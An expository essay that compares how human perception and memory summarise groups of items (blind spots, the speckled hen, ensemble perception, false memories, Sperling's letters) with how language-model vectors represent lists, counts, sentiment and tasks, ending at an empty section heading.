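People don't notice their blind spots, even when looking at plaid. Dennett explains that the brain has never received information from that part of the retina, so no process depends on it. He warns that even if the brain doesn't represent a hole in the plaid, it may not represent plaid there either.

Pessoa and colleagues find that Dennett uses the phrase "jumping to a conclusion" in two senses. Sometimes he means that the brain ignores the gap, so nothing in the brain represents that region. At other times he means that the brain labels the region, for example as "more plaid", which represents it without fine detail. Dennett illustrates labels with a drawing of a parrot. In one version, each region of the parrot has a single number that stands for its colour, as in a colouring book. Another version repeats the number at every point in the region.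 Both versions represent the colour of the whole region, whereas a drawing with no number there would not specify it.

Robin Walker and Jason Mattingley, in their commentary on Pessoa and colleagues, suggest that brain damage can separate ignoring missing information from supplying it. One patient, who paid no attention to the left sides of objects, often reported a whole shape when its left half was missing, even if the shape lay entirely where the patient's vision was intact. Apparently the patient's brain did not register that the half was missing. Three other patients, who were blind in one half of the visual field, also reported whole figures, but only when part of a real figure fell in the blind half. When half a figure was shown only on the sighted side, they saw it as half a figure. Their brains may have been supplying information about the blind side.

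In healthy people, researchers can look for effects that only a representation would cause. After watching something move, people see a stationary pattern drift the opposite way. Murakami showed people motion that seemed to continue across the blind spot of one eye, then tested the matching area of the other eye. The illusory drift appeared there, which is hard to explain if the brain had ignored the gap. An earlier experiment found no similar aftereffect for tilted stripes that seemed to continue across the blind spot. Pessoa and colleagues suggest that the brain may have completed the stripes at a later stage than the one that produces the tilt aftereffect.

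The distinction also matters for lists. Suppose a model must answer questions about a list of eighty entries from a single vector, and that vector received nothing from the forty-fifth entry. The model might still answer "an animal" when asked what kind of thing that entry was. The vector may represent all eighty entries as animals, or it may contain nothing about the forty-fifth and a later step may give that entry the same category as the others. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to find a part of the vector that represents the entries it received nothing from, and show that changing that part changes the answer.

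### The speckled hen

In an older puzzle, someone glances at a hen with 48 speckles. The hen looks speckled and many of its speckles are in view, but the person can't tell whether there are 48 or 47. The puzzle is how many speckles the experience contains. Gilbert Ryle put it to his fellow philosopher A. J. Ayer, and Roderick Chisholm discussed it in a 1942 article, "The Problem of the Speckled Hen".

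It was a serious problem for Ayer because he described perception in terms of sense-data, which are supposed to be what a person is directly aware of in seeing. If a sense-datum has exactly the properties it appears to have, four reasonable claims come into conflict:

1. The experience contains many speckles.
2. Whatever contains speckles contains a definite number of them.
3. People know what their own experiences contain.
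4. The person doesn't know how many speckles the experience contains.

Ayer held that the experience contains many speckles but no definite number of them. A hen must have an exact number of speckles, but a description of it can leave that number open, as "a hen with many speckles" does. Philosophers call "speckled" a determinable property and "having exactly 48 speckles" one of its determinates. Content is indeterminate, in this sense, when it includes the determinable but none of the determinates.

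Dennett similarly describes perception as settling some aspects of content within a space of possibilities. He discusses experiments by Ramachandran in which a grey square on a screen of flickering dots seemed to fill with the same flicker. When the whole screen then turned grey, people still saw a twinkling patch where the square had been, for up to ten seconds. Dennett asks whether the brain could represent twinkling without representing any individual twinkle. He leaves that open, but a similar experiment gives a clearer result. People who stared at a page with a blank area saw the area fill with text but couldn't identify any letters in it, so they seemed to see text that wasn't made up of particular letters.

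Pictures can be indeterminate, although some people who accept indeterminate descriptions assume that anything like a picture must be definite. Bellotto's painting has a definite number of dabs, but there is no answer to how many of the people on the bridge are wearing hats.

If an experience represents each speckle separately and represents that there are no others, it determines how many speckles there are. So an experience that leaves the number open must also leave something open about the individual speckles, such as whether a smudge near the tail is one speckle or two.

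Another answer is that the experience does represent every speckle, but the person hasn't counted them. This gives up the claim that people know everything their experiences contain. Somebody who reads the word "uncountable" sees all its letters clearly without knowing that there are eleven. They would have to count to find out, and a glance at a hen is too short for that. The comparison works best for speckles near the centre of view. Further out, the eye may not separate neighbouring speckles, in which case the experience wouldn't represent each one.

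The experience may also contain all the detail, including some that the person could not access even by trying to count. Psychologists have a related dispute about whether people experience more than they can report. Dennett would deny that experience contains such inaccessible detail, because he argues that there is no coherent difference between something's really seeming pink to someone and that person's judging that it seems pink. By the same reasoning, detail that affected no judgement wouldn't be part of how the hen seemed. His objection is about experience, however, and inaccessible detail is quite ordinary in a network's state. The "shark" coordinate in the earlier example was inaccessible in this way if no later step used it.

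### Testing the answers on a network

For a person, the three answers may be impossible to tell apart, since all of them allow the person to report "many speckles, I don't know how many". But they would lead to different predictions about a network that answers questions about pictures of hens from a single activation.

| Answer | Remove one speckle from the picture | Try to read the activation | Change the activation |
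|---|---|---|---|
| The number is indeterminate | The activation usually stays the same, apart from noise | A probe separates many speckles from few, but not 48 from 47 | Changing "many" affects answers, and there is no single speckle to remove |
| Each speckle is represented but not counted | The part for that speckle changes | A probe can find each speckle | Removing one speckle affects answers about that place |
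| The detail is present but inaccessible | The activation changes | A probe can find the speckles or their number | Changing that detail affects no answers |

If a probe fails to separate 48 from 47, the number may still be there in a form the probe can't read. Success can mislead too. Suppose that each possible speckle position has its own direction, d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. If the activation h is the sum of the directions for the 48 speckles on the hen, then

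h · (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …) = 48,

where the sum in brackets includes every possible position. A very simple probe can therefore read the exact number from a network that has never counted anything. The probe does the adding. To find out whether the network also uses the total, a researcher would have to change the activation along the summed direction and see whether its answers about number change.

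A real state may also represent some parts of the hen in detail and others only in summary. It could represent five speckles near the centre of view separately and the rest only as "many more", as the visitor's brain may hold one or two detailed Marilyns and a label for the rest of the wall. Adding a speckle near the centre would then change the activation in a specific way, while adding one near the tail might not change it at all.

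## What people keep of a set: experiments on perception and memory

Someone who glances at a speckled hen can report only that it has many speckles. Psychologists can learn more by asking separate questions about a group and its members. Ariely (2001) did this in *Seeing Sets*, using spots of different sizes. Two students, unaware of the experiment's purpose, saw a set of 4, 8, 12 or 16 spots for half a second and then a single test spot. Every set contained four sizes in equal numbers. In the more varied sets, each size was 1.4 times the next smaller one, so the largest spots were nearly three times as wide as the smallest.

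In one task, the students judged whether the test spot was larger or smaller than the average of the set. They answered correctly about five times out of six when the spot differed from the average by 6 to 12 per cent. When the sizes in the set went up in steps of 5 per cent, they reached the same accuracy with a difference of 4 to 6 per cent. The task was no harder with sets of sixteen than with sets of four.

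In another task, the students judged whether the test spot had been in the set. Some test spots fell between two of the sizes in the set and differed from both by at least 18 per cent. That is about three times the difference people need to tell a spot from a set of identical spots. The students still accepted these spots about as often as real members, even when the set had only four spots. They accepted spots outside the set's range of sizes less often, so they knew roughly what that range was. Ariely speculates that the visual system represents four or more similar items as a set and discards the information about each one.

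Psychologists call the ability to judge such group properties ensemble perception. *Ensemble perception of duration and size* summarises later studies that found it for brightness, orientation, location and the emotions of faces, and also for items that appear one after another.

### How the lure test works

Ariely's second task is a lure test. A lure is an item that was not in the set but is of the same kind as its members. Suppose people hear a list of animals that includes an owl but no eagle. If they later accept "owl" and "eagle" 70 per cent of the time each, hearing "owl" made no difference to their answers, and they remember something about the group that fits both birds. If they accept "owl" 70 per cent of the time but "eagle" only 20 per cent, they remember something about the owl itself.

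The choice of lures determines how fine a difference the test can detect. Suppose the list included owls but not eagles. People who accept eagles as readily as owls, but reject wolves, may remember only that the list was about birds. If they also accept wolves and reject only hammers, they may remember only that it was about animals. Similarly, animal names in a readout from a language model are evidence of detail only if the animals on the list score higher than other animals.

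People also differ in how willing they are to say yes. To get around this, Ariely ran a version in which he showed the students two test spots and asked which one had been in the set. They did only slightly better than chance.

A vague memory of every member can also fail a lure test. If people see each spot's size with an independent error of e per cent, the average of n spots has an error of only

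e / √n.

With an error of 40 per cent per spot, the average of sixteen spots would be off by just 10 per cent, so someone could judge the average well and still confuse members with lures. Ariely therefore simulated an observer who makes the best possible use of sizes seen with errors. An error of 12 per cent per spot accounted for the judgements of the average, but the membership results required 40 per cent. Going from four spots to sixteen should also halve the error in the average, but the students' thresholds hardly changed. Vague memories can therefore explain only part of the result, although the data come from only two observers.

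### Remembering words that were not on the list

In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) read six lists of twelve words to 36 students. Each list consisted of words that people associate with a lure, a word left off the list. For the lure "chair", the list included "table", "sit", "legs" and "seat". After each list, the students wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65 per cent of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the lure after 40 per cent of the lists, about as often as they recalled a word from the middle of a list.

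After all six lists, the students rated how sure they were that they had heard each of 42 words.

| Word on the test | Accepted as heard | Accepted with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| On a list | 86% | 75% |
| Missing word, such as "chair" | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related, such as "couch" | 21% | close to 0% |
| Unrelated | 2% | close to 0% |

The students remembered many individual words as well as what each list was about, since they had recalled most of the words on the lists and rejected most of the weakly related words. The first two rows alone would suggest that they remembered only what the lists were about, so a test whose only lures were the missing words would have made their memory look much coarser than it was.

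In a second experiment with longer lists, students recalled the missing word after 55 per cent of the lists. For each word they accepted on a later test, they said whether they remembered hearing it, perhaps recalling the speaker's voice or the word before it, or just knew it had been on the list. For lists they had already tried to recall, they said they remembered hearing 72 per cent of the missing words they accepted and 72 per cent of the accepted words they really had heard, so a vivid memory of an item is poor evidence that it was on the list.

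One explanation is that hearing "bed", "rest" and "tired" makes people think of "sleep", consciously or not, and they later mistake this thought for a word they heard. Another is that people remember a theme or typical example and accept whatever fits it. Roediger and McDermott compare their results with an older experiment by Posner and Keele, who showed people distorted versions of a dot pattern. These people later recognised the undistorted pattern, which they had never seen.

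The evidence from word lists favours the first explanation. James Deese, who introduced the procedure in 1959, measured how often the words on a list made people think of the missing word. This correlated at 0.87 with how often other people falsely recalled it. His list of words associated with "butterfly" produced no false recall, because those words rarely make people think of a butterfly. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott found in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* that lists designed to produce false memories also vary widely in how well they work.

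A list of animals is a less extreme case than a list of words all associated with one missing word. In a 1988 experiment by Hintzman, which Roediger and McDermott describe, false recognition of a word rose from about 8 per cent when the list contained no other words from its category to about 35 per cent when it contained five.

### Averaging a few samples

People might be able to judge the average of a set without representing the whole set, by looking at two or three spots and averaging those. Myczek and Simons argued in 2008 that such sampling might explain the results on average size, and Choo, Levinthal and Franconeri cite them as dissenting from the usual view.

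Ariely's figures allow a rough check of whether viewers could have judged the average from only a few spots. In the sets with 5 per cent steps, a spot picked at random typically differs from the average by about 5.5 per cent. Even one spot would therefore give nearly the precision he measured, so these sets are weak evidence against sampling. In the varied sets, a random spot is typically off by almost 40 per cent. To bring the error down to 12 per cent, a viewer would have to sample six or seven of the sixteen spots and see their sizes perfectly.

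A viewer could estimate the average size from only the largest and smallest spots, since Ariely's sizes were evenly spaced and the midpoint between those two would be close to the average. But someone who did this should have been good at recognising those two spots later, and the students showed little sign of that.

Some reports also describe people judging an average accurately without conscious access to the individual items. *Ensemble perception without phenomenal awareness of elements* treats this as a defining characteristic of ensemble perception. Deliberate sampling can't explain such cases, though the visual system might still sample the items before anything becomes conscious.

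When people judge the average of a set, they may do something between averaging every item and sampling a few. *The Whole Warps the Parts* (Corbett and Anthony, 2026) reviews evidence that extreme values count for less in people's averages and that items they attend to count for more. In one experiment, directing people's attention to one circle shifted the average size they perceived towards the size of that circle. *Science in a Blink* (2024) describes the mechanism as still debated.

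Rosenholtz (2017), in *What Modern Vision Science Reveals About the Awareness Puzzle*, questions whether the average has any special status. She knows of no study in which people judged an average better than their ability to tell whether a given size was in the set would predict. She suggests that people have something like a histogram, which records how common each size is but not which item has it. This proposal is hard to reconcile with Ariely's simulation, which needed very different amounts of error to reproduce the two abilities. If his students did have a histogram, it was too imprecise to distinguish sizes 18 per cent apart.

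### How the group biases judgements of one item

Brady and Alvarez found in 2011 that people remembered a circle's size as closer to the average size of the circles that shared its colour than it really was. The average should have no effect if people remember only the individual circles. The result also differs from what we would expect if they remembered only the average, since they could then do no better than give that average when asked about any one circle.

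This bias makes sense if memory contains both levels and people combine them. A standard way of combining them is

remembered size = w × size seen + (1 − w) × average,

with w = V / (V + N), where V is the variance of the sizes in the set and N is the variance of the errors in memory for a single size. Suppose V is three times N, so w is 0.75. People would then remember a circle of 1.05 degrees, in a set with an average of 0.85, as 1.00 degrees. As memory for the single circle gets worse, w falls and the answer moves towards the average. The bias reduces the typical error, since a noisy reading far from the average is more likely to be a mistake.

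Other experiments have found the opposite bias, and Corbett and Anthony tried to find out what determines its direction. They showed people nine circles for half a second. The target circle was always 1.05 degrees wide, and the other eight averaged either 0.85 or 1.25 degrees. People then saw a test circle and said whether it matched the target. When they learned the target's position before the display, the target seemed 0.026 degrees smaller among large circles than among small ones. When they learned the position afterwards, the difference was 0.064 degrees.

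In another condition, people were never told of a target and only said whether the test size had appeared anywhere in the set. This time, the size they were most likely to accept was 0.14 degrees larger after sets of large circles, a shift towards the average. The same reversal occurred when the circles represented the values of start-up companies and when bars represented numbers of votes.

Corbett and Anthony attribute the reversal to uncertainty about which item matters, but acknowledge that participants in this condition were also asked a different question. The sizes they chose are another problem, because a test circle of 0.8 degrees matched a member only in the sets of small circles, and one of 1.3 degrees only in the sets of large circles. Somebody with a perfect memory would have accepted more large test circles after a set of large circles, so the shift towards the average doesn't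 show that people misremembered any one item.

The bias away from the average is easier to interpret, because people judged the same circle in both kinds of set. Choi and Golomb (2024) also found this bias, and *The perceptual and mnemonic effects of ensemble representation on individual size representation* reports a consistent pattern with four and with twelve circles. However, contrast with the neighbouring circles could make the target look smaller without any stored average. The attraction that Brady and Alvarez found is therefore better evidence that people keep both levels.

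### Summary statistics at the edge of view

In Rosenholtz's broader theory of how vision summarises whole scenes, the visual system pools information over regions of the image that grow in proportion to their distance from the point of gaze. Whatever the image contains, the visual system computes up to 1,000 statistics for each region, such as the contrast at different orientations, and loses other details, including exactly where things are. *Demystifying visual awareness* distinguishes these image statistics from ensemble properties such as the average size of a set of items.

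To test what information the visual system keeps, researchers measure the statistics of a photograph and generate a new image that has the same statistics but is otherwise random. The two images belong to the same isostatistical region, in Fisher's sense of a set of samples with the same statistics. If the visual system keeps only those statistics, the images should look alike to someone who holds their gaze at the right point, although they differ in many details. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers.

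In an image Rosenholtz generated from a street scene, the street is easy to recognise, but the sign is illegible and the number and types of vehicles are hard to tell. For one pair of pictures that differ in a single place, the images generated for a gaze 5 degrees from the change look much the same, while those for a gaze 1 degree away are obviously different. Her laboratory's measurements agree with this, since human viewers had to look nearer to the changes that people generally find hard to spot in order to notice them.

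Rosenholtz and her colleagues found that a rich set of summary statistics, with a thousand numbers per region, preserves enough information to predict how well people identify a scene's type or notice that it contains an animal. Rosenholtz cautions that nobody has shown that a handful of averages would be enough.

### Sperling's letters

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. When he asked for all the letters, they could name only about four. In other trials, he played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters disappeared to indicate which row to report. People then named about three of the four letters in that row. Since they did not know in advance which row he would ask for, Sperling inferred that they still had information about roughly nine of the twelve letters when the tone sounded. When he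 delayed the tone by a second, most of this advantage was gone.

This method, called partial report, revealed information that full report had missed. The philosopher Ned Block takes this as evidence that people consciously see more than they can report or think about at one time, which he calls overflow. Block (2011) distinguishes a visual trace that lasts a few hundred milliseconds, a weaker trace that depends on continuing activity in the cortex, and working memory, which can last much longer but has a small capacity. In his view, people in Sperling's experiment experience the specific shapes of nearly all the letters, but only about four reach working memory before the rest fade.

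Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher (2016) argue in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* that people see more than a handful of objects but far less than they think they do. They propose that people see a few items in detail and the rest of the scene as summary statistics, much as Dennett had suggested for the wallpaper. Chong and Treisman (2003) had similarly suggested that people looking at a tree in leaf can compare the greens of individual leaves if they attend to them, but otherwise retain only an impression of varied greens.

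Critics of overflow need to explain how people could report any row without having consciously seen every letter. Perhaps information about the other letters was unconscious until the tone directed attention to it. Phillips's *Perception and Iconic Memory* proposes that the tone affects the experience itself, because later events can change how people perceive earlier ones. People might then experience the row they were asked about in detail on every trial without ever experiencing all three rows that way.

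Block's strongest reply, in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), is that his critics must accept a peculiar "generic" kind of conscious representation for the remaining letters, in which someone sees a letter without seeing any particular shape. *An embarrassment of richnesses* raises a related problem about circles of different sizes at the edge of view. If the experience of them consists of a representation of their average, every circle should look average in size.

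Cohen and colleagues could answer that the representation includes the spread of sizes as well as the average. Its content would then be "circles of various sizes", which is indeterminate in the way Ayer proposed for the speckled hen. Block finds this indeterminacy peculiar, but the people who saw a blank area fill with text, and could not identify any letters in it, seem to have had roughly this kind of experience.

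*Deflating inflation* notes that people miss significant distortions at the edges of images. Such failures are the critics' best evidence, because one would expect people to notice the distortions if they experienced those parts of an image in detail. Cohen and colleagues conclude that ensemble statistics appear to capture all of perceptual experience.

Defenders of rich experience reply that such tests measure too little. Haun, Tononi and colleagues (2017), in *Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?*, reject the claim that experience is poor. Contributors to a symposium on their paper suggest studying how people describe scenes in their own words, or how skilled artists draw them. Some evidence suggests that direct questions miss information. Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits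 of visual perception*, found that people's explicit reports of statistics understate what they represent about a set, although information can affect behaviour without being conscious.

Rosenholtz thinks both sides misread the failures, because the tasks are harder than they look. For example, following four moving dots among nine means distinguishing the right set of four from 125 other sets. To compare a standard memory test with ordinary seeing, she used VGG-16, a neural network trained to recognise objects, and measured distances between the activations that different pictures produce in one of its last layers. Activations for different arrays of eight coloured squares, which people find hard to tell apart, were about as far apart as those for views of a street that differed only slightly in camera angle and traffic. People could therefore be uncertain enough to fail the memory test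 and still identify a real scene quite well. The experiment was small, and distances in one network may not match human perception, but it suggests that people could have a rich impression of a scene without any detail they cannot use.

It does not refute Block, because such detail could still exist. Block points out that the inquiry risks being circular. To decide whether someone was conscious of a letter they cannot report, we would first have to know whether being able to report something is part of being conscious of it. Sperling's inference that information about roughly nine letters was briefly available holds either way.

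## How one vector can stand for many similar items

The simplest way to represent a group with one vector is to average the vectors of its members. An attention head does this when it spreads its attention weight evenly over a list. The average of the vectors for eighty animals points almost exactly in the direction of the category "animal", but it may still contain information about each animal.

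### Averaging eighty animals

Suppose each animal's vector has length 1 and consists of two parts at right angles,

xᵢ = √a × c + √(1 − a) × uᵢ,

where c is a direction that all animals share and uᵢ is a direction that belongs to one animal. Both have length 1, so a is the fraction of the squared length that comes from the category. Suppose also that the individual directions are at right angles to one another. The average of N animals is then

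m = √a × c + (√(1 − a) / N) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N).

The category part is the same as in a single animal. The individual parts point in N different directions, so their squared lengths add up to N × (1 − a)/N², or (1 − a)/N, and the average has length √(a + (1 − a)/N). Its inner product with a member is a + (1 − a)/N. Its inner product with a lure is a. Dividing by the length of the average gives the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

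cosine with a member = √(a + (1 − a)/N)

cosine with a lure = a / √(a + (1 − a)/N).

If half of the squared length comes from the category, so that a = 0.5, the values are as follows.

| Animals averaged | Cosine with a member | Cosine with a lure | Cosine with the category direction c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.943 |
| 80 | 0.712 | 0.703 | 0.994 |
| 800 | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.999 |

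With eight animals on the list, members still score noticeably higher than lures (animals not on the list), but with eighty the difference is less than 0.01. Two members have a cosine of only 0.5 with each other, so the average of eighty animals resembles a lure more than the members resemble one another.

### Why the members are not lost

A decoder can recover the members by subtracting the category part from the average and taking the inner product of the remainder with each animal's individual direction. If these directions are exactly at right angles to each other, the inner product is positive for every member and zero for every lure.

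In superposition the directions are only nearly at right angles, so a fairer test uses random ones. In 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of two random directions is typically about 1/64, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. If we count the contribution of one member as 1, a member reads 1 plus interference from the other 79, and a lure reads 0 plus interference from all 80. The interference partly cancels, which leaves a typical error of √(80/4,096), or 0.14. Members and lures therefore differ by

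√(4,096/80) ≈ 7 standard deviations.

A threshold halfway between them would misclassify about one animal in 6,000. The small gap between 0.712 and 0.703 was misleading because both numbers consist mostly of the category part, which is the same for every animal.

In a real network, a wouldn't be exactly the same for every animal, since some are more typical than others. A lure with a = 0.52 has an inner product of 0.510 with the average, higher than an ordinary member's 0.506, so a tool that ranks animals by similarity to the vector would put that lure first. Subtracting the category part avoids this error, but related animals can still cause others. If the list contains many birds, an eagle that isn't on it will score above zero unless the decoder also subtracts what birds have in common.

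The separation of seven standard deviations also depends on the vector containing nothing else. If the network adds an unrelated vector with a random direction and the same length as the average, the separation falls to about 0.8 standard deviations, too little to identify members reliably. The category remains easy to read because its part of the vector is eighty times as strong as any one animal's part.

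### Keeping order, exceptions and number

Averaging loses the order of a list, even when it preserves which items are in it, because addition gives the same result in any order. A network can preserve the order by changing each item's vector according to its position before adding the vectors. Researchers call this binding an item to its place.

For example, let "shark" be (1, 1, 1, 1) and "owl" be (1, 1, −1, −1). Their sum is (2, 2, 0, 0) in either order, but the total depends on the order if we first multiply the second item, number by number, by the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). "Shark, owl" then becomes (2, 0, 0, 2), and "owl, shark" becomes (2, 0, 0, −2). To find the second item of "shark, owl", we multiply its total by the same pattern again, which gives (2, 0, 0, −2). This has an inner product of 4 with "owl" and 0 with "shark", so the second item is "owl".

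With eighty animals and random patterns of plus and minus signs in 4,096 dimensions, the right animal for a given place still scores about five standard deviations above the wrong ones. But binding also multiplies each animal's category part by a different pattern, so the eighty parts no longer point in the same direction. The category is almost unreadable from the total until a later step undoes one of the patterns. A network that needs both the category and the order might also store a plain average.

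A vector can also combine a typical item with a few members' deviations from it. An attention head produces something like this when its weights are uneven. Suppose it puts 20 per cent of its weight on the last animal, an owl, and spreads the rest over the other 79. With a = 0.5, the resulting vector has a cosine of 0.83 with the owl, 0.70 with the other members and 0.69 with lures. Read by similarity, it represents a group of animals whose last member was an owl.

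None of these averages records how many animals there were. A sum would, since it gets longer with every animal. But transformers rescale the residual stream vector before each layer uses it, which removes most of the information in its length. To keep track of the count, a network needs to represent it as a direction or set of directions.

### Counting along a curve

The best-studied example of such a code comes from predicting line breaks, a task that involves no lists. Many emails, court rulings and scanned articles break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the breaks, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is tokens of different lengths. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose rewrapped to widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks in the right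 places with high probability.

The character count is a summary, because a huge number of different lines have, for example, 42 characters. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95 per cent of their variance. They also found ten features that divide the curve into overlapping stretches. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them.

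Gurnee and colleagues explain why storing the count as a distance along one direction would work badly, although a linear probe's high accuracy might suggest that the model does this. After rescaling, points on a single line can differ by at most 180 degrees, which leaves little more than one degree for each of the 150 counts. Giving every count its own direction at right angles to the rest would separate them perfectly but take up 150 dimensions.

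A simplified version of the curve shows how a few extra dimensions help. If the 150 counts are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring counts are 2.4 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.999, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. Two more dimensions can hold a second circle, which the counts go around five times, so neighbours there are 12 degrees apart. Counts that differ by 30 share a position on the second circle but not on the first. With both circles, the cosine drops below zero for counts that differ by 15 and rises again to 0.65 for counts that differ by 30. Gurnee and colleagues found fainter ripples of this kind in the model and showed that they are optimal when a sharply bending curve has to fit into a few dimensions.

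The curve also makes the count easy to compare with the line width, which the model represents on a similar curve. An attention head rotates one curve relative to the other so that their inner product is largest when the count is slightly below the width. If both quantities lay along a single direction, the inner product would be the count times the width, which keeps growing instead of peaking near the end of the line. The model uses several such heads with different offsets because one alone gives similar results for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model represents the length of the next word almost at right angles to the number of remaining characters, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

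In one prompt, the line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average vector for 42 with the average for another count, even when they changed only the six dimensions. The model therefore uses this summary, although it is imprecise and probes are typically off by about five characters.

Attention heads build the character count directly from the tokens. In the first layer, each head estimates how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiplies that number by an average length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. A model could count the animals in a list in a similar way, but line breaking is common in training text, while the exact length of a list may matter too rarely for a model to develop such a detailed representation.

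### Summaries at punctuation

A model's activations at the comma after an opinion may represent whether the opinion was positive. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to predict whether one of them, John, feels excited or nervous. The attention heads that collected the information for this prediction attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about John's taste in parties.

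To measure the commas' importance, the researchers copied in vectors from a version of the story with the preferences reversed. They also fixed the attention weights so that the model couldn't attend to other tokens instead. Changing only the phrases reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38 per cent, changing only the commas by 37 per cent, and changing both by 75 per cent.

The model relied more on punctuation when the preferences were further from the rest of the story. In another version of the stories, each preference ended with a full stop. When nothing separated the preferences from the rest of the story, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference, this ratio rose to 1.15.

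Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews that contained commas and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and replacing each comma's entire vector with the average comma vector lowered it by 19. So nearly everything the model used from the commas for this task lay along one direction, which separates positive from negative but doesn't show whether the reviewer wrote "dull" or "dreadful".

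The commas may hold much more than that. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) trained a copy of a model to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. This worked best for punctuation and words such as "the", and worst for nouns and adjectives. This may be because a noun's vectors have to represent the noun itself, which leaves less room for the words before it.

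Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted such tokens from the input and measured how well models answered questions. This is weaker evidence, because deleting words also makes a text harder to understand. Removing punctuation lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 43.0 to 41.9 per cent on a test of academic knowledge, and from 38.8 to 35.9 per cent on questions about long texts. Removing articles made no real difference to the model's accuracy on the long-text questions.

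Some models rely on punctuation more than others. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, then set selected activations to zero. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the model failed without the activations at the full stops and question mark, and performed well with only those. The same was true of one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. Even the GPT-2 result may be only weak evidence that punctuation marks hold summaries of sentences. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was enough, but it comes at the end of the example prompt, where a model of this kind would normally produce its answer anyway.

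### Worked examples condensed into a task

Given the text "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can continue with "Yellow" without being told that the task is to name colours. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) found that the vector at the last arrow largely captures the task, so the examples are no longer needed.

They first ran the examples with an unrelated final item, such as "Plum", and saved the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's own vector with the saved one. On 18 tasks, including translation, plurals and the capitals of countries, the models kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with the examples. With neither the examples nor the vector, they reached 10 to 20 per cent of that accuracy.

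Different examples of the same task gave similar vectors, as one would expect of a summary. Hendel and colleagues then left the examples of one task in the prompt but inserted the vector for another. The model relied mainly on the vector, performing the inserted task with accuracies of 77, 78 and 95 per cent on three pairs of tasks.

It is less clear how much the vector retains of the particular examples. Hendel and colleagues found that the words the vector for capitals makes most likely include "capital" and "cities", but also "Paris", "Madrid" and "London". We can't tell from this list whether those cities were among the examples or are just typical capitals.

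Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry information about the task, and made a vector from these heads' output. The vector made the model perform the task even in ordinary prose that looked nothing like the original examples. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), which extends the method to models that process images, explains that researchers average the heads' activations to make the vector. Averaging over many prompts mostly cancels out the details of any one set of examples, so the resulting vector is little evidence of how much detail the model had kept. Todd and colleagues also found that adding two of these vectors sometimes produces one that triggers a more complex task.

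Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and works like one example. This predicts a specific weakness. Suppose a simple linear model has seen two examples, in which input x₁ goes with output y₁ and x₂ with y₂. It can answer a new input x with

y₁ × (x₁ · x) + y₂ × (x₂ · x).

If x₁ and x₂ have length 1 and are at right angles, x₁ gives y₁ and x₂ gives y₂. But if the model first averages the two examples, its answer is a multiple of y₁ + y₂ whichever input it receives, because averaging loses the information about which output belongs to which input. The first formula preserves this information by multiplying each output with its input before adding, which is a form of binding.

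Dong and colleagues proved that such weighted sums arise in simplified transformers. They then designed one-to-one mappings that a single combined example can't represent, and confirmed that task vectors fail on these mappings in real language models. Inserting several vectors at once gave better results on a range of tasks. A task vector may therefore work for capitals because the model has already learned them and the vector only has to indicate what to retrieve.

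*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to form task vectors and to use them at the same stage of training. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tries to construct a vector for understanding negated sentences, which is harder because the same rule has to apply whatever the sentence is about.

### Training a model to compress

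The models in these experiments formed summaries without being trained specifically to do so. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, instead trained models to produce them. They added a few "gist" tokens after the prompt and changed the attention pattern so that later tokens could attend to the gist tokens but not to the prompt, which meant that any information the model needed from the prompt had to pass through the gist tokens.

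Compressing prompts into gist tokens shortened them by a factor of up to 26 with little loss in output quality. Good output shows that the gist tokens preserve what the model needs to follow an instruction, but they may not preserve its exact wording. Each gist token also gives later tokens a separate vector at every layer, so it can hold more information than a single activation.

### How much one vector can hold

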